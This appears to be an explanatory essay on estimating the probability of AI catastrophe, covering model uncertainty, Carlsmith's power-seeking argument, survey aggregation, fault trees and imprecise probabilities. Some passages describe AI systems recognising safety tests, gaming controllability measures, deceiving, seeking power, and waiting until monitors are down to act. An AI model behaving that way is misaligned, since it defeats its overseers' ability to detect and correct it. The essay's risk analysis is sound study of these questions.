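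The concerned group and the sceptics also expect different futures, though the difference may not show by 2030. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If people are still clearly in charge in 2080, that will be evidence against the concerned group's view.

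In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which favoured the XPT experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a ratio of about 3.7. A sceptic can accept that progress is fast and remain just as confident about control. But anyone who accepts the much higher risk that LEAP's experts gave for a rapid-progress scenario has to raise their overall estimate as that scenario becomes more likely.

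Evidence about control itself is harder to interpret. Lohn cites one finding that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time, and another that they recommend using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The likelihood ratio for each finding depends on how often a controllable model would do the same in the same artificial situation, which nobody knows. Lohn also points out that the crises resembled the Cold War around 1960, and that we don't know how far real leaders would follow such advice. He thinks studies like these reduce our ignorance, but that most of the work remains to be done.

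Good behaviour may be even less informative than bad behaviour. Suppose a controllable system has a 1% chance of failing a particular test, and an uncontrollable one has only a 5% chance because it usually recognises the test. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, so it would lower the forecaster's estimate only from 13.25% to about 12.9%. A failure has a ratio of 1/5 and would raise the estimate to about 32%. The small effect of a pass is close to what the essay describes, but a failure would still change the estimate substantially. If the test were unfair and tricked controllable systems into failing just as often as uncontrollable ones, neither result would change the estimate.

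Incidents in real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but people can still explain them afterwards to suit their theory. The concerned group may say that an incident proves AI is escaping human control, while sceptics may say that people contained it and will learn from it. Both groups could state beforehand how likely they think it is that the same developer will have a similar incident within a year of claiming to have fixed the problem. If the concerned group says 60% and the sceptics say 20%, a second incident would favour the concerned group by 3 to 1, and a year without one would favour the sceptics by 2 to 1.

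## The chance that the model behind the number is wrong

To turn evidence about AI into a probability of catastrophe, a forecaster needs a theory, model or argument about how one would happen. Model uncertainty is the chance that this account is wrong. It affects reassuring estimates as well as alarming ones, and it can be far larger than the calculated risk.

### An argument that gives one in a billion

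Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a safety report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Its readers want to know the chance of catastrophe, whether or not the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

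Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possible flaw then adds about one in a million, so the overall chance is about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if a refined calculation lowered that figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, because almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

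The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, although physics may have a better record than medicine.

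Some scientists have given probabilities much smaller than one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much greater. The formula supports the milder conclusion that a tiny figure is still the chance of disaster if the argument holds, but we have to add the second term to get the overall chance.

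Doubt about an argument usually pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 5% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 99% | 10% | 20% | 91% |

In the first row, a modest doubt makes the estimate about fifty times higher. In the last row, the same doubt raises humanity's estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 9%. So anyone who puts p(doom) very close to 0% or 100% has to be extremely confident both in their argument and in what follows from it.

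Ord and colleagues point out that a small chance of error in an argument hardly matters when the probability it gives is moderate. But arguments about AI are much less secure than arguments in physics. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and is as likely to be flawed as sound, the overall chance could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, depending on how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed.

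### How careful calculations go wrong

An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing extra heat. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through an error in calculation, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

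P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

If each part has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 97% chance.

Models can fail even when experts understand the theory and know that lives are at stake. Before the first atomic test, Trinity, in 1945, physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Published versions of Compton's odds conflict, but any such figure depends on having included every reaction that matters. If the calculated odds were one in three million, then with the same two chances of one in a thousand as before, the overall risk would have been about four in three million.

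Nine years later, weapon designers did leave out a reaction that mattered. The Los Alamos laboratory expected its Castle Bravo test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

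The safety argument for the Brookhaven laboratory's particle collider had a subtler flaw. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

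Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a mistake in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. Finding a flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is real.

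Nuclear engineers deal with long chains of possible failures by breaking them into parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. The study's engineers used two kinds of diagram on a larger scale than anyone had before. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could happen next as each safety system works or fails. The engineers gave each branch a probability and combined these to estimate the probability of the whole accident.

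A system's chance of failure depends on whether its parts can fail together. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the figure is about 11 in 10,000. An engineer who knew each pump's failure rate exactly but left out the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eleven.

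WASH-1400 gave precise accident odds with error bounds, but a later review concluded that the bounds were too narrow. Error bounds usually allow for uncertainty about the numbers in a model, such as how often a pump fails, but not for the chance that the model has the wrong structure.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies a similar method to AI. He considers systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. He lists six steps through which such systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

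| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
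| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls his figures subjective and unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He finds premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, much harder to judge than whether people could build a perfectly aligned system. If the other five probabilities stay fixed, the overall estimate is 12.8% multiplied by the probability of premise 3.

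| Probability of premise 3 | Total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

Two people who agreed with Carlsmith about everything except alignment could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Even if one of them were certain that alignment is hard, their total would be at most 12.8%.

But changing only one premise is artificial. If we learnt that alignment was extremely difficult, we would probably also expect more serious failures and more trouble containing them. If we raise premises 3 and 4 to 80% and premise 5 to 60%, the total becomes 19%. When Carlsmith put low and high values into all the premises, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

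### Does dividing the argument into stages bias the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one mistake in this kind of calculation the "multiple stage fallacy". A person can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%, but Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was neglecting the connections between the stages, since a candidate who has survived the early ones is probably stronger than he looked.

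Carlsmith accepts that his own method carries this risk. People may fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier premises had come true. They may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so that every extra step lowers the final estimate. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of his premises is false, for example if there is no strong incentive to build a dangerous system but someone builds one out of scientific curiosity. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for routes like this.

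Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps can cause the opposite mistake, because a person who estimates the risk in one go may not notice how many things have to happen first. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also reworked his argument with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. When he reversed the premises to estimate the chance that people would avoid catastrophe, he got about 95%.

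These checks show that Carlsmith's numbers are consistent, but they are weak evidence that the numbers are unbiased. He knew his original answer when he chose the new numbers, and he admits he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises. Estimates from someone who hadn't seen the six-step version would be a better test. The staged version is still more useful than a bare 5%, because a critic who thinks 40% is too low for premise 3 can raise it and calculate how the final estimate changes.

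### One survey, six answers

Carlsmith chose one number for each premise, but other people would choose different ones. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates asked 42 people in the AI risk community to estimate the probabilities of six similar steps, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that an AI system outside human control causes a catastrophe.

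Bates then used a computer to generate 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, the computer picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. More than half of the results were below 3%, although about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability.

The results are mostly low because one small probability makes the whole product small, however large the others are. Suppose there are three steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. Half of the possible combinations give a product below 1%, but one in eight gives 73%. The arithmetic mean of the products is 12.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 3%.

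The ordinary mean is the right one here for someone deciding what odds to accept on a bet. If one bag of 1,000 balls has one red ball, another bag of 1,000 has 500, and a coin toss decides which bag you draw from, your chance of drawing red is 25%. If you sold bets on red at the geometric mean, about 3%, you would lose money over many draws. The geometric mean would be better suited to noisy estimates of one quantity, but Bates treats the simulated forecasts as a range of worlds we might be living in, like the two bags. The ordinary mean of those forecasts was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

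Bates also mixed answers from different people, which loses the link between one person's answers. Someone who expects AI to be easy to control will probably give low answers to several questions. Suppose one person gives 20% to each of six steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of about 27%. If we shuffle their answers, the mean falls to 2.8%, even though neither person has changed their mind. Bates acknowledged this weakness and later multiplied each respondent's own answers together for comparison.

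| How to combine the answers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask for the overall chance directly and average the answers | 23.2% |
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Shuffle the answers, multiply, then take the ordinary mean | 9.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean | 2.3% |
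| Shuffle the answers, multiply, then take the geometric mean | 1.6% |

The figures in the table all come from one survey of 42 people, so they differ almost entirely because of the method. If we think each respondent is equally likely to be right about the risk, 17.3% is the most natural of the calculated figures. The 1.6% is a poor guide to betting odds. Bates still has a good point about the spread, because an average of 17% can hide a split between many people who think the risk is tiny and a few who think it is enormous.

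All of these calculations also assume that catastrophe requires every step to happen. Some of Bates's readers objected that avoiding catastrophe might be the outcome with many requirements. If there are six requirements and each has a 60% chance of being met, the risk is about 5% when catastrophe needs all six and about 95% when survival does. We can't learn which structure is closer to the truth by estimating the individual probabilities more carefully.

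### Fault trees for AI

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them. Researchers would like to borrow from nuclear engineering, but traditional risk assessment relies on analysts identifying most possible failures in advance. An AI system that people use for thousands of purposes can fail in ways nobody has listed.

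The usual methods also focus on broken parts. Barrett and colleagues explain that these methods have worked best on machines that behave predictably and don't learn or develop new abilities. A fault tree that contains only malfunctions would leave out any harm from an AI system whose parts all work as intended.

The model may also be wrong because it ignores the possibility of an opponent. Carlsmith notes that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that was seeking power would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to stop it. If two independent monitors are each out of action on 1% of days, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both will be down when an accident happens on a random day. But a system that can tell when the monitors are down, and wait for a day when both are, has about a 4% chance of getting one within a year and a 31% chance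 within ten years. The monitors are equally reliable in both cases, but multiplying their failure rates gives the right risk only for the accident.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to address some of these difficulties. Jackson and colleagues ask assessors to consider a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace paths from each feature to possible harms, and from harms back to the features that could enable them. They consider harms that could result from the system's competence as well as from its incompetence. They then put each risk into a band and record their assumptions, since there is too little history to support an exact figure.

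This should make it harder to overlook a danger just because people don't usually discuss it. When the evidence is thin, bands also avoid the false precision of decimal places. But assessors have to imagine a path before they can put it in a band, and a system more capable than they are might find one they can't imagine.

Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on the others. An analyst could use one to include the flood that disables both pumps, or to let evidence that alignment is difficult raise the chance of several later failures at once. But experts have to supply many more numbers. Six yes-or-no events that can all affect one another may need 63 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues warn that experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated estimates even for individual probabilities.

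*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* holds that the most dependable assurances about advanced AI will be ones that people can prove. A proof would remove many doubts about the reasoning, but it would apply to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. If that description left something out, a catastrophe ruled out by the proof could still happen, so P(X) in the formula would be above zero even though P(X | A) was zero.

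### Can anyone estimate the chance of their own error?

A critic might object that this process never ends, because every estimate needs another estimate of its reliability, and so we can never reach a usable number. Ord and colleagues agree that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would require a further argument, which could be flawed too.

They answer by applying the objection to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the safety report's figure of one in a billion. There is still a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, so the overall risk is about one in ten million. Even with this much doubt about their method, the risk is a hundred times the report's figure.

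People can also estimate an argument's reliability by looking at how often similar arguments have failed. And they can look for independent arguments that support the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%. The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, used several arguments. It argued that any black holes would quickly decay, that any that didn't decay would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable, uncharged ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

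Neither solution works as well for AI. There is no long record of arguments about superintelligence that turned out to be right or wrong. The arguments are also less independent than they look, because a system that could recognise one safety test could probably recognise several. The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the main argument is mistaken. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what this chance is even for the collider. In the case of AI, someone who rejects Carlsmith's argument could still think AI will cause a catastrophe in some other way.

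The critic is right that a model can't supply the whole probability of its own error, so any figure for it will rest partly on judgement. But partial identification can set limits on the overall risk here too. Suppose people agree that an argument for a 10% risk has at most a 20% chance of being flawed. Even if they have no idea what the risk is when the argument is flawed, the overall risk must be between 8% and 28%. That rules out 1% and 60%, although anyone who considers the argument less reliable must accept a wider range.

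### What a controllability measure would change

A good measure of controllability would reduce some of this uncertainty. Bates's respondents disagreed most about whether a misbehaving AI system would go on to disempower almost everyone. The 14 self-described experts put the probability at 75.9% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. A measure of how well people can contain such systems would directly inform that estimate. In Carlsmith's argument, a measure that settled premise 3 would raise the total from 5.1% to 12.8% if alignment is hard, and reduce it to zero for this route if it isn't. It might also lower the probability of premise 4, because companies would be less willing to release a system they knew they couldn't control.

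However, the measure itself could be wrong, so part of the uncertainty would move there. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from a new system at 10%, and the measure then shows that people can control it. If the measure works on this system, the risk falls to 0.1%. If it doesn't, the result tells us nothing and the risk remains 10%. With a 20% chance that the measure doesn't work, the overall risk is

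0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2.1%

The measure has cut the risk estimate by almost four fifths, so it is worth having. But nearly all of the remaining 2.1% comes from the chance that the measure has failed. Even if the measure showed no risk at all, the total would fall only to 2%. Reducing the chance of failure from 20% to 5% would lower the total to 0.6%. Once a measure exists, researchers may therefore learn more from checking whether it works on highly capable systems than from making its readings more precise.

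The reassuring result should also make the forecaster slightly suspicious of the measure. Suppose a working measure would have given that result only half the time, while a failed one would always give it because the system can game the test. The chance that the measure has failed then rises from 20% before the test to 33% after it, which makes the overall risk 3.4% instead of 2.1%.

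## Ranges, weight of evidence and belief functions

A forecaster who allows for flaws in her model may still give a single number, such as 3.4%. An insurer with records of a million drivers might give the same number for a driver's chance of crashing next year. Hardly anyone would call the insurer's figure arbitrary, because it rests on far more evidence, but readers can't see that difference from the number alone. Some philosophers and risk analysts therefore want forecasters to report more than a single probability.

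### What a probability leaves out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes how the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin illustrate the problem with three tennis matches. Suppose you know that Anna and Beth are equally good. You have never heard of Carla or Diana. You have heard that Emma and Fiona are badly mismatched, but not which of them is better. You might give every player a 50% chance of winning. If you then learned that Anna had won her last match against Beth, you would hardly change your estimate, but learning that Emma had won her last match against Fiona would change it a lot.

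Averaging the two sides' estimates in the adversarial collaboration on AI gives 10%, but most participants thought the risk was either far below or well above that, so the average is like the estimate for Emma.

In 1921, Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its amount, which he called its weight (*The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*). New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Scott Alexander compares a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias. Both get a 50% probability of heads, but the estimate for the fair coin has more weight. Keynes wasn't sure that weight had much practical importance, though he returned to the idea when he wrote about investment. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that he insisted "very uncertain" did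 not mean the same as "very improbable".

Also in 1921, the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds or can work them out from statistics, from uncertainty, where they can't. Roulette and fire insurance involve risk in Knight's sense, while AI catastrophe is an uncertainty. Weight of evidence suits AI better than Knight's two categories because it comes in degrees, and we have some evidence about AI.

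The number of decimal places in an estimate is a poor guide to the weight of evidence behind it. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reaches its figure by partly discounting an estimate of 42.22%. The figure is higher than in an earlier version, and the post attributes most of the rise to a change in the model rather than to new evidence. Another change to the model could presumably move the figure by several percentage points.

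People who prefer single probabilities can still represent the weight of evidence by how easily an estimate changes. If you start by considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, seeing one toss land heads raises your probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. If you had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head would raise it only to 50.5%. Philosophers call this resistance to change "resilience". A forecaster could report a p(doom) of 10% and explain what evidence would change it and by how much.

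### Ellsberg's urn

Resilience doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on odds they know. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one marble.

| You win if the marble is | Winning marbles | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
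| Blue | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both choices seem sensible, but no single set of probabilities can justify both. If r, b and y are your probabilities for the three colours, preferring red to blue means r > b. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" means b + y > r + y, so b > r.

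One way to justify the choices is to judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. Red is then better than blue, by 1/3 to 0, and "blue or yellow" is better than "red or yellow", by 2/3 to 1/3. But people may choose this way for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions the suggestion that they suspect anyone offering them a bet of rigging it. Some experiments have also found that these choices are less common than researchers used to think.

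### A set of credences

An imprecise probability represents a belief as a set of credences instead of one. The set is like a committee whose members each have an exact credence and update it on new evidence in the usual way. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue vary from 0 to 2/3. This range resembles those in partial identification, but it represents the person's belief, not just the values the data leave open.

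The philosopher Isaac Levi, an early defender of this approach, thought that someone could examine the evidence with a clear head and conclude that any definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Critics of p(doom) say much the same, but Levi did not give up on probability. Peter Walley, a statistician, developed the mathematics in a 1991 book and argued that when we have little information, even clever reasoning will not produce a uniquely reasonable answer. The philosopher James Joyce defends sets of credences as a way to represent the weight of evidence. He would assign heads a probability of exactly 50% if the coin is known to be fair, and the whole range from 0 to 100% if its bias is unknown.

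Adam Elga, a philosopher who thinks credences should be precise, gives a good example for the view that they can be imprecise. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Insisting on 38% would be odd, but 0.01% also seems wrong.

A range can also come from precise estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence will arrive this century and a 50% chance that nobody will have solved alignment by 2100, but doesn't know how the two are related. The chance that both happen is at least 10%, because the two figures add up to 110%, and at most 50%, the smaller of the two. Multiplying them gives 30%, which is correct only if the two events are independent.

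A wide range can come from conflicting evidence as well as from a lack of evidence, so its width isn't a reliable measure of how little we know, though Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a version of the idea that it is. If two equally reliable witnesses have studied a coin, and one says it favours heads while the other says it favours tails, we have plenty of evidence and still don't know what to expect.

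### Why ranges are hard to use

Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100% can't learn, although that range seems the most honest one for a person who knows nothing. Even evidence that is 100 times as likely if AI is safe as it is if AI will cause a catastrophe would leave the range unchanged.

| P(doom) before the evidence | P(doom) after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 0.1% to 99.9% | 0.001% to 91% |
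| 1% to 99% | 0.01% to 50% |
| 10% to 90% | 0.1% to 8% |

A committee member who is certain never changes their mind, and members who are almost certain change it very little, so a range of 0 to 100% stays the same whatever evidence comes in. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley replied that a range only slightly narrower can give reasonable results. However, the table shows that the result depends heavily on exactly where the range begins and ends. Two people could both say that they started out knowing almost nothing, but the one who started at 1% to 99% would end up with a maximum of 50%, and the one who started at 0.1% to 99.9% would end up with a maximum of 91%.

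Advocates of imprecise probability usually want the evidence to set the range. On this view, as Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, the range includes every credence compatible with the evidence. When there is hardly any evidence, the range may include nearly every credence, and new evidence then fails to narrow it. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma between accepting this inertia and escaping it in ways that seem to require going beyond the evidence. Seamus Bradley nevertheless argues that some imprecise models are better than single probabilities at letting people learn and at giving the same answer however we describe the problem.

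The ends of a range may also be too exact. A forecaster who can't justify a p(doom) of 13% may find it just as hard to justify a range of 6% to 21%. Lyon (2017) suggests treating such beliefs as vague and presents evidence that doing so can make a group's combined credences more accurate.

Another difficulty is that new information can widen a range. The philosopher Roger White imagines a friend who writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the markings so you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. Suppose the coin lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads only if the claim is true, and you know nothing about the claim, so your credence in heads widens to a range of 0 to 100%. It would have widened in the same way if the denial had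 landed facing up. Philosophers call this dilation.

Dilation could also affect a p(doom). Suppose the two people who would read a discovery of new security flaws in opposite ways sit on one forecaster's committee. Both start at 10% and give the discovery a 50% chance of happening this year. The more worried member would move to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, while the other would move to 7% if it happened and 13% if it didn't. Either way, the forecaster will go from exactly 10% to a range 8 percentage points wide.

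Dilation isn't enough to reject imprecise probability, though it seems strange to know in advance that the news will leave you less sure. A real committee could split in the same way without any of its members making a mistake, and Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar effects arise in a much broader class of theories.

The most practical objection to ranges is that people have to act as if they had a single credence, whatever range they report. Elga sharpens the objection with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone whose credence in heads runs from 0 to 100% could reasonably refuse each bet, because it might be a bad one. But the two bets together guarantee a profit of £5, and anyone with a single credence would accept at least one.

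Elga originally claimed that no rule for acting on imprecise credences could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found a rule that does, and he accepted the correction, though the rule gives odd results in other cases. The choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn also don't fit any single probability, so not everyone acts as if they had one. But making decisions with a range requires a rule, and different rules can lead to different actions.

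### Belief and plausibility

In May 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a brief by Lohn that proposes another way to report ignorance. Lohn distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. He thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, and that a single probability mixes the two.

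Lohn names the two limits for his partly hidden die, which shows one star and two blanks. The *belief* in rolling a star, 1/6, is the strength of the evidence for it. The *plausibility*, 4/6, is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. He puts the probability at 1/3.

We can apply this to AI by dividing 100% into three parts: evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Lohn writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I], and uses these formulas:

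belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in this sense differs from credence. In Lohn's example, Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies an 80% belief that he did it but no belief that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness might still happen to be right. Shafer (1992), one of the theory's founders, also uses a partly reliable witness as a central example.

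Lohn points out that a p(doom) of 25% could mean very different things. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] describes someone who has all the relevant evidence, most of it reassuring. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also gives a probability of 25%, but it describes someone who knows almost nothing and considers catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

He also suggests that people with very different probabilities could agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. He takes estimates of 0.1% and 25% from the adversarial collaboration and constructs a triplet for each side.

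| | For (belief) | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

If these triplets were right, the two sides would disagree only about the reassuring evidence and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but he thinks the two sides probably do disagree about the evidence for catastrophe.

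### Testing the formula

Lohn's formula for probability gives strange results when all the evidence is on one side. His brief does not include the following check. He uses the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] for an expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest. The formula gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0) = 1, a 100% probability of catastrophe. A triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999] would also give 100%. If you had seen only one face of the die and it had a star, the formula would make a star certain. For someone with no evidence, it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

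If we instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, [0.2, 0, 0.8] gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. This result is less absurd, but the even split is another use of the principle of indifference, so the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The even split also changes Lohn's comparison of the two groups. His triplets then give the sceptics a probability of about 25% and the concerned group about 50%, so the gap shrinks from a factor of 250 to a factor of 2. Other triplets with the same belief could restore the original gap, but we can't tell from the published probabilities which triplets the participants would have chosen.

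The computer scientist Judea Pearl offers a better translation in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He observes that people who say they are only 20% sure of something usually expect their listeners to become more confident of it, not less. He turns 20% support into a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25. A listener who started at 50% would move to 56%, and one who started at 1% would move to about 1.2%. These small shifts make sense because 20% support is weak evidence. But the listener needs a starting probability, and critics of p(doom) would ask where it came from.

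### Two experts, several answers

Lohn also shows how to combine the opinions of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Suppose that neither admits any ignorance, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. We multiply each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
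- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1. The belief in catastrophe and its plausibility are then both 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

The results change if the experts admit ignorance, or if an analyst decides to trust them less.

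| What the 15% and 20% mean | Belief, Dempster | Plausibility, Dempster | Belief, Yager | Plausibility, Yager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else is evidence against catastrophe | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Everything else is ignorance | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Everything else is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.076 | 0.59 |

So the same two percentages can produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Asking the experts what they meant would remove some of this variation, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule and decide how reliable the experts are.

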